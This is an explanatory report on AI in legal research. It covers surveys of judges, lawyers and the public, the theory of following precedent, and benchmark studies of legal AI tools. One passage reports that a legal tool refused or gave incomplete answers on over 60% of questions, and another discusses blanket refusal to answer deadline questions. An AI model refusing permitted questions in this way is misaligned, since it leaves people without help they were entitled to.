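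The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They set quotas so that the sample matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity. But people who earn money from online surveys are probably more at ease with chatbots than other people are, so the 16.3% may be too high for the whole country. Among people with a recent dispute, use fell with age, from 26% of those aged 18 to 24 to 10% of those aged 55 to 64.

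### Using AI without trusting it

Bankruptcy judges were the heaviest users in the federal survey, with 32% using AI weekly or daily, but half were concerned about its effect on the judiciary and 40% were optimistic. Magistrate judges used it less and were more optimistic, with 47% optimistic and 30% concerned. Each group had only about 30 members, so the order could easily change in another sample, but the results still show that frequent use does not require a favourable opinion.

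The judges' comments explain why. One law clerk finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI system to write its own version. Ten of the eleven cases the AI system cited were fake. One judge had heard of an AI summary of a transcript that included a witness who never testified. News of errors in other judges' published opinions had put some judges off. A judge who has had 3,500 to 5,500 cases open at a time did not expect to notice invented cases in lawyers' briefs unless the opposing lawyer pointed them out.

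In a Thomson Reuters Institute survey, a third of state court professionals chose the loss of professional skills as the possible consequence of AI that troubled them most, more than chose any other answer. A federal judge raised the same concern about recruitment, noting that the students of 2025 will be the law clerks of 2030. More accurate citations would not address this concern, because a tool that always found *Hale* and *Pruitt* would give a young lawyer even less practice in finding them.

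Lawyers who frequently use AI have also become more guarded. Law360 found that 73% of frequent users at firms held a positive view of it in 2025. A year later, 44% saw both advantages and drawbacks, so at most 56% could have held a positive view. Law360 suggests that experience has made their expectations more realistic.

What people say about trust does not reliably predict what they do. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues ran three survey experiments with legal and law-enforcement professionals, who expressed scepticism about algorithms but were willing to use them. The study concerns criminal justice, where algorithms predict reoffending and match faces, so it does not measure trust in legal research tools, but it gives a reason to doubt that a sceptical lawyer will check every citation.

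Only 6% of the UK chatbot users relied on AI alone, and the average user drew on 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for people who had not used a chatbot. Some used the chatbot to check on their lawyers, which left one user unhappy that a solicitor had verified a building's height on Google Maps. JUSTICE also found that chatbot users were less likely to have consulted a solicitor, by 34% to 45%. This could mean that chatbots replace solicitors, or only that people who cannot afford a solicitor try a chatbot. Experiments are needed to test how far lay people believe AI legal advice when they see it.

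### AI in a judge's hands

In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, well before chatbots became common, 56% of Americans found it unacceptable to use a computer program to assess the risk posed by people up for parole, while 42% found it acceptable. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, covers both this survey and a 2024 experiment by Kim and Peng in which Americans preferred human judges to AI ones. Members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than members of the majority did.

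Opinion polls cannot show whether people object to the machine itself or to something that usually comes with it, such as having no chance to speak. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, separated these in two experiments on Americans recruited to resemble the national population. Each participant read one story in which a man named John Smith fails to get a refund for a camera, is refused bail, or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether the judge was a human or an algorithm, whether Smith had a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow how the decision was reached. The stories described both kinds of judge as highly competent. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

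| Change to the story | Effect on fairness, September 2020 (1,710 people) | Effect on fairness, March 2021 (5,086 people, bail only) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human judge | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Decision that outsiders can follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second experiment, a hearing and an understandable decision together raised perceived fairness about as much as using an algorithm lowered it. People therefore saw an algorithm that offered both as roughly as fair as a human judge who offered neither, though a human judge who offered both would still be seen as fairer. The algorithms' average rating was about 4.2, slightly above the midpoint of the scale, compared with about 4.8 for the human judges.

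Participants' beliefs about how accurate and thorough the judge was accounted for more of the gap than their beliefs about whether John had a voice or was understood. This analysis is exploratory, because the researchers did not vary those beliefs at random. If it is right, public resistance could weaken as evidence of accurate AI decisions builds up, but Chen and colleagues did not test that. Both experiments took place before ChatGPT existed.

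None of the three stories depended on precedent. The camera dispute depended on whether there was a smudge on the lens, and the bail decision depended on predicting what John would do. A participant could accept an algorithm's decision about a smudge without believing that it could tell whether *Sorrel* had undone *Pruitt*.

Few judges propose to hand over the decision, so a more realistic arrangement is for AI to make a recommendation and a judge to have the last word. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested this arrangement in two experiments with 7,651 participants. They also varied whether the human judge reviewed the case thoroughly or briefly (NJB, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*). Adding the human judge closed the fairness gap, even when the review was minimal. The gap closed completely among White and conservative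 participants but only partly among some others. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people rated decisions made jointly by a human and an AI system about as fair as purely human ones.

This is convenient for courts that want to use AI, but a little alarming. If a quick glance from a judge satisfies the public, public approval is not evidence that the judge would catch a mistake.

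People seem to accept AI most at the start of the process. The National Center for State Courts (2023) summarises research in which people inside and outside the legal professions accepted AI for a judge's initial search for information. It suggests that people may be so used to search engines that another one does not bother them, or that they may think AI will stop judges from forming an opinion first and then looking for material to support it. *The Rule of Law or Robots* comes closest to this topic, with an experiment on AI law clerks whose research may inform a ruling but does not decide what the law says. It examines whether such help is acceptable, not whether people expect the AI clerk to find the right cases.

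In a poll by Rev, a transcription company, Americans were open to law firms using AI for research but much more cautious about judges and court officials doing so. Three quarters wanted the use of AI in legal settings to be disclosed, including 12% who wanted this only for high-stakes tasks. Rev sells to the legal industry, so the finding that people are comfortable with AI in law firms needs more support than the finding that they want disclosure.

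### Where the groups agree and differ

Judges draw much the same line as the public. In the federal survey, 33 of 110 judges used AI for legal research, five used it to inform decisions and two used it to make them. Their rules for staff follow the same pattern. A fifth of the judges said they formally prohibit AI in chambers, but one of them, quoted by LawNext, allows clerks to use Westlaw's AI for legal research. Another judge permits AI but does not let it write any part of an order or opinion. These surveys did not ask lawyers, who would be the first to notice a missed precedent, how they would feel about arguing before a judge who relies on AI.

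The clearest disagreement is over whether AI will help the courts, as most state court professionals expect, or harm them, as most voters expect. The two groups answered different questions, but they also had different experience with AI. Court staff have AI tools that save them time on drafts and research, while voters mostly hear about AI in court when it produces something fake. Courts would also keep much of the saved time, and litigants would benefit only if their cases moved faster or cost less.

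The groups also want different things from AI. A federal judge wants a precedent and can usually open it in Westlaw. A tenant using a chatbot wants to know what to write to her landlord, and may never see the cases that should support the answer. If the answer relies on *Pruitt* and ignores *Sorrel*, the judge might notice the mistake, but the tenant may drop a good claim.

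## Why following precedent is hard to automate: legal theory

Even if a search tool found *Hale*, *Pruitt* and *Sorrel* every time, Ortega's lawyer would still have to work out what they mean for her case, because none of the three concerns ice on a shared staircase. Legal theorists have argued for about a century over how lawyers do this. If lawyers follow a method, a program might be able to follow it too, but if part of the job is a choice that only a court can make, better software will not remove it.

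### Similar facts and relevant facts

Suppose Ortega's neighbour, Lind, also slips on natural ice on an outside staircase, but her staircase leads only to her own flat and is part of her lease. Descriptions of the two accidents would share almost every word, so an embedding search would rate them as very similar. A court might still decide them differently, because the landlord in *Pruitt* won when the ice was in a place that one tenant controlled.

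Frederick Schauer, in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, argues that similarity in law depends on what the law is trying to achieve. Airport inspectors treat vodka like water, but officials enforcing the ban on selling alcohol to minors do not. A person may have two identical diamonds, one bought and one stolen, yet usually only the bought one is legally hers. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* argues more generally that any two things share some properties and differ in others, so calling them alike is unhelpful until somebody names the property that counts.

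This is a sound objection to software that only compares wording, though everyday similarity is often a decent guide. Schauer retells a story by the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes about a Vermont justice of the peace who had to decide a dispute over a broken churn. The justice looked through the statutes, found nothing about churns, and ruled for the defendant. Holmes was mocking people who cannot see the general legal question behind the object. Schauer thinks Holmes went too far, because lawyers organise a good deal of law around ordinary things, and one well-known article was called "The Law of Ponds". That is partly why a search for "ice" and "stairs" finds as much as it does.

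The objection is weaker against AI in general. Schauer and Spellman (2017), in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, argue that lawyers begin by perceiving that one case resembles another, and that this perception depends on knowledge, training and experience. Their argument does not imply that only people can acquire this skill. Software can also learn from examples, as ROSS's search engine did from passages that its contractor had graded. But a program will learn to recognize legal relevance only if its training examples are graded for legal relevance, and shared subject matter is much easier to grade.

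### How much a decision decides

In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Company* (1916), New York's highest court held Buick liable to a man whose car had a defective wheel, although he had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick. Schauer observes that the decision would plainly be a precedent for a case about a Toyota, or about a part other than a wheel. It is much harder to say whether it covers a case like the one about the snail in the ginger beer.

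The legal scholar Arthur Goodhart proposed in 1930 that a reader could find a ruling by combining the facts that the court treated as material with the result. This method would appeal to a programmer because the text usually contains both. Schauer objects that it does not determine how generally to describe the facts. In the Buick case, the thing that broke could accurately be described as part of a Buick, part of a car or part of a consumer product. Goodhart and three other scholars were still arguing about the method in the *Modern Law Review* almost thirty years later.

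Copying the sentence in which the judges state their ruling does not solve the problem either. Few judgments contain such a sentence, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when one does, later courts do not treat its exact wording as binding.

Later courts decide how broadly a ruling applies, one case at a time. Edward Levi, an American legal scholar, traced this process in 1949 using the rule that the maker of an "inherently dangerous" product could be liable to people with whom it had no contract. In the 1850s a New York court applied the rule to mislabelled poison. Over the next six decades courts extended it to a coffee urn and, in *MacPherson*, to a car. Levi concluded that courts remake a rule as they apply it. A careful reader of the poison case could have guessed that the rule would grow, but could not have learned from the opinion that it would cover a coffee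 urn.

### Rules that change in use

A court can also narrow a rule by distinguishing the case that created it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who receives trust property as a gift from a trustee who had no right to give it away. The court orders her to return it. In a later case, another recipient has already used such a gift as security for a loan, and the court lets her keep it, although her case meets every condition of the first ruling. Even a lower court may distinguish a higher court's decision, which it has no power to overrule. But it may only add conditions to the earlier ruling and, as with *Pruitt*, the earlier result must stand.

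Theorists explain this power in different ways, and each explanation would require different software. If a precedent lays down a rule, a program could extract the rule and apply it, but it would also have to identify when to make an exception. If a precedent applies underlying principles, the program would have to identify the court's justification and determine whether it extends to the new facts. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond argues that a precedent is a judgment about the balance of reasons in one case, and that later courts must treat that judgment as correct. His view is the easiest of the three to program. The software needs a list of the reasons on each side and a record of which ones prevailed.

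Overruling raises a different difficulty, which Schauer illustrates with the example of boiling an egg. Someone who boils an egg for six minutes and likes the result will boil the next one for six minutes because it worked, not because she has to. A judge bound by a precedent has to follow it even if she thinks it was a mistake. Schauer's *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) Is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* separates binding precedent from ordinary analogy for the same reason.

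A model that learns patterns from past decisions can be misled by how many there are on each side. If its training data contain 300 judgments for landlords in ice cases and one later ruling for a tenant from the state supreme court, the 300 may well lead it to the wrong answer. Its designers have to give it a way to recognise that the single ruling overrides the others. A citator or a list of courts and dates can help, so this is an engineering problem.

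### Precedents as rankings of reasons

Researchers were building programs that generated arguments from precedent decades before chatbots. In the 1980s, Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed HYPO, which covered trade secret law. It described each case by features, later called factors, that favour one side or the other. It generated arguments in three steps, first citing a precedent for one side, then distinguishing that precedent or citing a contrary one for the other side, and finally replying for the first side.

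Representing a case as a set of factors leaves out nearly everything else in the judgment. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021), for example, represents *Yokana*, a trade-secrets dispute, as three factors and a loss for the plaintiff.

CATO, a program from the 1990s for teaching law students to argue from cases, added a way to play down a difference between cases. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) explains that CATO arranges its factors in a hierarchy, and one factor can replace or cancel another only if the two have a common ancestor. Ortega's opponent might say that the light in *Hale* had been broken for weeks, whereas the ice in her case was a few hours old. Suppose a neighbour had phoned the landlord about the ice that morning. The weeks and the phone call both come under the broader heading "the landlord had a chance to know", so the call can replace the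 weeks. The program can make this argument because a person has already drawn up the hierarchy.

HYPO and CATO produce arguments without working out which results the precedents permit. John Horty's *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011) sets out a logic for doing this, now known as the reason model. It represents a precedent by its factors, its result and the court's reason, which is a set of factors that all favour the winner. In deciding the case, the court ranks that reason above any set of opposing factors present. Adding factors for the winner to the reason cannot weaken it. A later court may decide a new case only in a way that keeps all the rankings consistent, so that no set of factors ranks both above and below another.

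Ortega's and Lind's cases show how this works. We will set *Sorrel* aside for now, as if it were 2018, and add a few invented details. The tenants in *Hale* and in Ortega's case knew about the danger, and in each of the three ice cases somebody had reported the ice to the landlord.

| Case | Factors for the tenant | Factors for the landlord | Result and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hale* | Shared area; weeks-old danger | Tenant's knowledge | Tenant won because of the shared area |
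| *Pruitt* | Report to the landlord | Natural ice; private area | Landlord won because of the natural ice |
| Lind | Report to the landlord | Natural ice; private area | Undecided |
| Ortega | Shared area; report to the landlord | Natural ice; tenant's knowledge | Undecided |

The two precedents produce two rankings:

- *Hale*: shared area > tenant's knowledge
- *Pruitt*: natural ice > report to the landlord

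Lind has to lose. The report is the only factor in her favour, so a decision for her would rank the report above natural ice, but *Pruitt* ranks natural ice above the report.

The precedents leave Ortega's case open, though each rules out one argument. The landlord cannot win merely because she knew about the ice, since that would rank her knowledge above the shared area and contradict *Hale*. Ortega cannot win merely because a neighbour reported the ice, since that would contradict *Pruitt*. But neither precedent ranks a shared area against natural ice. The court may rank the shared area higher and decide for Ortega, or rank natural ice higher and decide for the landlord. Its ranking will then constrain the next court. If Ortega wins because of the shared area, the next tenant who slips on natural ice on a shared staircase must win too, unless her landlord can point to a factor that was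 missing from Ortega's case.

The model therefore explains precisely how courts can change the law while following it. Although it starts from reasons, it permits exactly the same decisions as the older, rule-based limits on distinguishing.

The result still depends on how someone reads each case. On a narrower reading of *Hale*, the tenant won because the area was shared and the danger was weeks old. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats such readings, which include every factor favoring the winner in the reason for the decision, as a special case of Horty's model. On this narrower reading, *Hale* does not establish that a shared area alone outweighs the tenant's knowledge, so Ortega's landlord can again argue that she saw the ice.

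*Sorrel* shows how much the labels matter. The customer won although the ice was natural, so the decision ranks something above natural ice. If the encoder labels that factor "premises open to customers", it does not apply to Ortega and her case stays open. If the encoder labels it "area that the owner controls and many people use", it also covers the shared staircase, and the landlord can no longer win on natural ice alone. The landlord would have to argue, as the model allows, that natural ice and Ortega's knowledge together outweigh the shared area, although neither does so separately. If Ortega had not seen the ice, that argument would not be available, and the model would require a decision for her.

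A computer can check these rankings almost instantly. The old dispute about how broadly to read a decision is now a dispute about which labels to choose, and in that form it is easier to overlook.

The rankings also don't show that the judges in *Sorrel* rejected the idea on which *Pruitt* rested. The two cases are consistent under either label, so the model keeps both. To detect the rejection, a program would need some record of why each court ranked the factors as it did.

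Courts and dates are easier to formalise. Di Florio and colleagues use both to resolve conflicts between precedents. They even allow decisions from the same week to count as simultaneous, because neither court would have had the chance to consider the other's. But they deliberately leave open what makes an earlier case relevant, so anyone using their logic has to define relevance themselves.

### Judging AI by legal warrant

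Most tests of legal AI check whether an answer is accurate or whether its citations are real. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose checking whether the cited authority entitles the system to make its claim. They call this entitlement legal warrant. A claim has legal warrant if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies to the situation (including the court and the stage of the case), is current on the relevant date and has the status that the answer gives it. An answer that presents a dissent as binding law fails on status, even if it quotes the dissent perfectly.

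Their main example is a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether she has 30 days to appeal. An AI system says yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule is real and does set a 30-day appeal deadline, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The answer would pass a check for real and relevant citations, yet someone who read it on day 40 might give up an appeal she could still bring.

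Taranukhin and Shwartz also judge how the system responds to what it does not know. The system may need to narrow its answer, ask for a missing fact, warn the user or correct a false premise. Refusing to discuss deadlines at all is also a failure, because the rules support a useful answer. This part of the proposal matters most to people without lawyers, who may not know that the deadline depends on who the other party is.

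So far the evidence for the proposal is thin. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three answers to each of six questions and labelled the 42 pairs of claims and authorities in them. They gave the faulty answers real, relevant sources, so the exercise shows that an answer can pass simpler checks and still fail on warrant, but not how often AI tools fail this way. They say the idea would be less urgent if scoring warrant rarely changed the verdict on real systems. They estimate that a first test of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time, plus preparation. An AI grader would be cheaper, but it can make the same mistakes as the system it is grading.

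A deadline in a written rule is also an easy case for the idea. *Hale* is harder, because Ortega's lawyer wants to cite it for the broad claim that a landlord must take care of every shared part of a building, and experts could disagree about whether the decision goes that far. Taranukhin and Shwartz would have graders record such disagreement, credit a system that identifies it, and penalise one that presents the broad reading as settled. A good-faith argument for extending the law can have warrant even if it loses in court, if the system labels it as an argument and discloses the authority against it. Their proposal does not determine how *Hale* should be read.

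### What better tools could change

Legal theory can make research sound harder than it usually is, because theorists write about hard cases. Schauer gives an easy case, *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), in which an English court found no contract between a buyer and a seller of cotton who each had in mind a different ship called *Peerless*. He says it would be silly to deny that this is a precedent for a dispute about tea, or about two ships called *Excelsior*. Lawyers describe such a precedent as "on all fours" with the new case.

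Schauer thinks that identifying the relevant precedent is seldom so simple. This may be true of disputes in appeal courts, but a lawyer who reads *Pruitt* and advises Lind not to sue has also applied a precedent, even though the matter never reaches a court. Much other research consists of finding the leading case on a familiar point or confirming a settled standard. The theory gives no reason why a program should do this kind of work worse than a person.

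Many of the difficulties in this section are limits of present tools, and rerankers, agents and citators already reduce some of them. Ashley and his successors needed people to read each judgment and mark its factors. A language model can now propose those factors, and researchers can test how well it does so. Failing to notice that a court has overruled a case is another limit of present tools, since a competent lawyer with a citator would usually notice.

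Some philosophers of law would say that Ortega's open question already has a right answer, the one that follows from the principles that best justify the past decisions as a whole. If they are right, a sufficiently good program might find that answer before any court does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that in some cases the law supports more than one outcome, and in those cases there is no single right answer for a program to find. There is no agreed way to tell which kind of case Ortega's is, so even if a program found the right answer, it would be hard to prove that the answer was right.

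Better software also cannot give an AI system legal authority. A precedent binds because of the court that decided it, however good or bad the reasoning. An AI system could write a more persuasive analysis of icy staircases than the state supreme court's, and no judge would have to follow it. A legislature could change that by giving a machine's rulings legal force, but this would be a political decision about who should make law.

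Human researchers face both of these limits too. Ortega's lawyer cannot make *Hale* cover ice by reading it more carefully, and the landlord's lawyer will read the same page differently. If a program reports that Lind's claim is hopeless and Ortega's is open, and lists the arguments each side has left, it has done the research about as well as anyone could. A prediction that Ortega will certainly win goes further than the precedents allow, whether it comes from a program or a lawyer.

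## Tests of finding cases and answering legal questions

Lawyers misjudged their own searches long before AI. In 1985 the information scientists David Blair and M. E. Maron published an experiment with about 40,000 documents that lawyers were using to defend a large lawsuit. The lawyers described what they needed, and paralegals ran keyword searches, revising them until the lawyers believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then sampled documents that the searches had not returned and had the lawyers judge whether they were relevant. The searches had found about 20% of the relevant documents.

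Nearly 80% of the documents that the searches returned were relevant, which helps explain the lawyers' confidence, since they could not see the relevant documents that the searches had missed. Many of those documents used unexpected words. For example, people who might have been to blame for an accident wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty".

These documents were evidence, not court decisions. Judges use more uniform vocabulary, so recall in a case-law database is probably higher than 20%. Measuring it requires looking for what the search missed, and tests of AI tools seldom include that step. They usually compare an answer with the points and authorities that an expert considers necessary. This shows when the tool missed a case the expert expected, but not when both missed a useful case.

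The choice of database also matters. Susan Nevelow Mart, a law librarian, entered the same searches in six legal databases and compared the first ten cases each returned. About 40% of the cases appeared in only one database, and about 7% appeared in all six. Some of this variation is harmless, since two databases can list different but equally good cases. But if Ortega's lawyer searches only one, she can't tell that another would have put *Pruitt* on the first page.

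### Early AI systems

The chatbots of 2023 mostly answered legal questions from memory. Matthew Dahl and colleagues asked several of them questions about real federal cases, from who wrote an opinion to whether two decisions agreed. The average hallucination rate was between 58% and 82%, depending on the model, according to Magesh and colleagues. Most models did no better than guessing on whether two decisions agreed, the task closest to cross-referencing.

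Legal publishers said that retrieval would largely solve this problem. In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said that it cut hallucinations in Westlaw's AI tool "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues tested such claims with just over 200 questions, which they registered in advance so that they could not adjust them to the results. Most were general research questions or depended on the law of a particular place or period. Others asked for simple facts about a case or contained a false premise. One false-premise question assumed that Justice Ginsburg had dissented when the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage. She had joined the decision, but Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool, accepted the mistake and added more false information.

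The researchers checked every answer by hand and counted it as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4, which had no legal database. Retrieval therefore reduced hallucinations, but by much less than the publishers had suggested.

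A tool can also have a low hallucination rate because it gives few complete answers. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete, meaning that it refused to answer, did not address the question or cited nothing. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions and Westlaw's tool on 42%. Excluding incomplete answers, roughly one in five of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinations, compared with more than two in five for both Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI.

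Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study covered only one of its products, Ask Practical Law AI, which was the wrong tool for case-law research. The company had not given the researchers access to the right one, Westlaw's tool. When it did, Westlaw's tool produced the worse result. Thomson Reuters also said that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy and that its customers rarely asked questions like those in the study. The objection about the questions has some force, because the researchers wanted to find weaknesses. The 33% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often Westlaw's tool failed in ordinary legal work. LexisNexis replied that it had promised real citations, not perfect answers. The answer that presented *Casey* as current law would satisfy that promise, because *Casey* is a real case. However, LexisNexis had also advertised "accurate and authoritative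 answers", and the *Casey* answer did not fit either part of that description.

Both publishers have since replaced these products, and the underlying models are several generations old. People still quote the rates as if they described the tools now on sale.

### Four products and a group of lawyers

None of these tests showed how well lawyers would have done on the same questions. In October 2025, Vals AI, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems, published a comparison with lawyers in *VLAIR* (2025). Large law firms, including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith, supplied 200 questions on American law with reference answers. Vals gave the questions to three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT. Lawyers with research experience from another firm had two weeks to answer and could use anything except generative AI.

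Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited authorities 40%, and clear presentation 10%. The four AI products scored 74% to 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) took its title from this result.

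ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal products, at 80%, but scored an average of six points lower on authorities. This suggests that a legal database helps more with finding the right source than the right answer. ChatGPT's web search gave it the advantage on one type of question, those that needed the most recent information.

Two of the published examples show what the lawyers and the AI products each lacked. One question asked whether California law lets a buyer undo a deal or claim triple damages if "a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers recognised the vocabulary of securities sales, found the right statute and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some mistook it for a real estate question. The other question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has power over nonprofit organisations. The AI products gave the general rule and its exceptions,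 and scored between 80% and 100%. The lawyers gave a short answer that left out most of the exceptions and scored 18%.

The lawyers' average was low partly because of this brevity. They received fewer zeros than the AI products, so they were less often entirely wrong or silent, but they lost many points by omitting parts of the model answer. A client who wants a quick answer might have preferred theirs, though a lawyer is often researching an exception, which a short answer may leave out.

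Vals AI also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions by an average of 31 points, and that when the lawyers won, they did so by an average of 9 points. These margins do not fit the overall scores. If AI won 150 questions by 31 points and lost 50 by 9, it would be about 21 points ahead overall, not 5 to 9. Vals must have calculated the margins on some other basis, perhaps by using the best AI answer to each question, so the overall scores are safer to quote.

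Only 14 questions involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, and scores on these were 14 points lower on average. The questions also included instructions on where to search, such as "Search federal case law to answer this question". The products therefore did not have to choose the right body of law, which is part of research.

### The vendors who stayed out

The study did not include CoCounsel, Lexis+ AI or any other product from the largest publishers. *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, a news report published the same day, noted that all the market leaders were missing. Vals lets vendors withdraw before publication. Some vendors had signed up when legal research was part of an earlier Vals study, but chose not to appear once it became a separate study. *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published.. ‘The Big Players Didn’t Play’*, from Practice Source, reports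 that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published. In the earlier study, published in February 2025, LexisNexis withdrew from every task except research after Vals had written the report, according to Xira.

When vendors can withdraw their products from a test, the published average can rise without any product improving. Suppose six products would score 60, 65, 70, 75, 80 and 85, an average of 72.5. If the two weakest withdraw, the average rises to 77.5 and the market looks stronger than it is. Vendors may also withdraw for other reasons, such as a disagreement about method or an upcoming new version, so withdrawal does not prove that a product did badly. Readers cannot reliably tell from the remaining scores whether the missing products did well or badly.

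Vals tests each product only with the vendor's approval, so it could hardly have run the study without this concession. Independent researchers have trouble testing these products themselves, since legal AI systems have far more restrictive conditions of use than AI systems in other fields, as Magesh and colleagues found. Vendors can still advertise the results they like. Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* calls independent testing "crucial" and mentions a Vals study in which CoCounsel outperformed its competitors at tasks such as summarising documents.

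Neither of Vals's research tests includes a score for Westlaw's AI research, even though it was the product that federal judges used most in the survey by Jaitley and colleagues.

### Complete answers only

In 2026 Vals built a harder test, which measures AI models rather than finished products and does not depend on vendors' consent in the same way. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 413 questions, written by 15 practising attorneys with an average of 15 years' experience. Each question took about four hours of attorneys' time to write and review. The attorneys invented the facts so that a model could not simply reproduce a memorised answer.

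In one sample question, a Virginia haulage company leases two refrigerated trailers through a finance company. The trailers break down, their manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the haulage company stops paying. The question is whether it may stop. It may not, because under Virginia's commercial code the obligation to pay on this kind of lease becomes irrevocable once the customer has accepted the goods. To answer correctly, a model has to identify the kind of lease, find the section that governs it and explain why the finance company gave no warranty.

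Each model works as an agent for up to three hours. It can search the web and CourtListener, open documents and look up passages in what it has saved, but it has no citator. For each question, the attorneys listed the points and authorities that a correct answer must contain, about nine on average. An answer passes only if it contains all of them and every web address it cites leads to the authority named.

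Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the 13 models in the paper, fully passing 42.9% of the questions. It did so mainly by finding and reading sources, and passed 8.7% without tools. But long searches did not improve the other models' results. Kimi K2.6 made about 112 tool calls per question, four times as many as Opus, and passed 15.5%.

Scores have risen since. On November 5, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 55.77% on Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a public ranking that uses 208 of the questions. Three models tied for second with 55.29%, one question behind. With so few questions, a score in this range has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the order at the top means little. The improvement over Opus 4.8, which scores 43.75% on the same 208 questions, is large enough to take seriously. Prices vary far more than scores. One of the three models in second place,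 Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max, cost $0.59 and took about five minutes per question, while another, Claude Fable 5.1, cost $23.06 and took almost an hour.

OpenAI's Astra for Law is not in that ranking. When OpenAI launched it in September, the company reported that Astra for Law fully passed 54.0% of the questions, compared with 38.7% for the same model, GPT-6 Astra, with ordinary web search. Vals's own figure for GPT-6 Astra is similar, at 39.42%. The legal index and instructions therefore seem to have added about 15 points. That is more than most changes of model add, though by November several general-purpose models had reached about the same level using Vals's standard tools. OpenAI called its November update of Astra for Law a "top performer" on the test.

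The results by question type are the most relevant to precedent. Some questions require the model to reconcile several authorities, for example by comparing states or resolving a conflict between decisions. Drozdov and colleagues found that the models passed 20.4% of these and 29.9% of the rest. The gap appeared in every model and remained after adjusting for the number of required points and sources. These questions are the closest any of the tests comes to cross-referencing, such as explaining how *Hale* and *Pruitt* can both stand, and the models did worst on them.

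Questions that depended on whether a rule was still good law were only slightly harder than average, which is surprising because the agents had no citator. Agents can often learn a rule's status from later opinions or current statutes, but this does not mean they would notice a silent conflict like the one between *Sorrel* and *Pruitt*.

Pass rates also varied by area of law. In the November ranking, the average across all models was 48.8% for health law and 15.9% for family law. The best model passed 10 of the 22 family law questions. Vals did not test the cause of the gap, but one possible reason is that administrative and health questions often depend on published regulations that a search can find, whereas family law differs from state to state and leaves much to the judge.

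A high score would not show that a model is good at precedent in particular. About 70% of the 413 questions involve interpreting a statute, and the trailer question can be answered almost entirely from Virginia's code.

### How AI can beat lawyers and still fail

AI products scored higher than lawyers in one Vals study, but in another the best model failed 44% of the questions. These results seem to contradict each other mostly because of differences in grading.

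Suppose an AI system answers Ortega's question with the right rule and cites *Hale*, *Sorrel* and *Denby*, but never mentions *Pruitt*. Under the 2025 rules, a grader who considered the omission minor could give the answer two points out of three for accuracy, two out of three for authorities and full marks for presentation. Its score would be 70% (33.3 + 26.7 + 10), one percentage point above the lawyers' average. Under the 2026 rules, if *Pruitt* is one of nine required points, the same answer meets the other eight and fails.

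Under such a rule, occasional misses on individual requirements lower the score sharply. A system with a 90% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, would meet all nine only 39% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 fully passed on 42.9% of its answers, but the same answers earned 85.4% of the available points. The models' results would have looked much stronger if Vals had made partial credit its main measure.

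Partial credit suits a lawyer who knows the field and wants a first draft, because she can add *Pruitt* herself. The stricter rule suits anyone who means to rely on the answer as it stands, so it better measures whether AI can replace the researcher. It can be too strict, since 4.3% of runs failed only because a web address was invalid or led to something else, which a lawyer could often fix in a minute. But these are a small part of the failures. On 29.5% of the questions, models missed at least one of the points that the attorneys had marked as most important.

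Nobody has published a score for lawyers on Legal Research Bench. The lawyers in the 2025 study often gave correct but incomplete answers, and all-or-nothing grading would have lowered their scores a lot. The best models' score of 55.77% therefore means they are not yet reliable enough to use unchecked, but it doesn't show that they are worse than lawyers. The 2025 study did test lawyers, but they came from one firm and had to answer questions from many fields without asking for clarification. A specialist in California securities law would do better on questions in that field.

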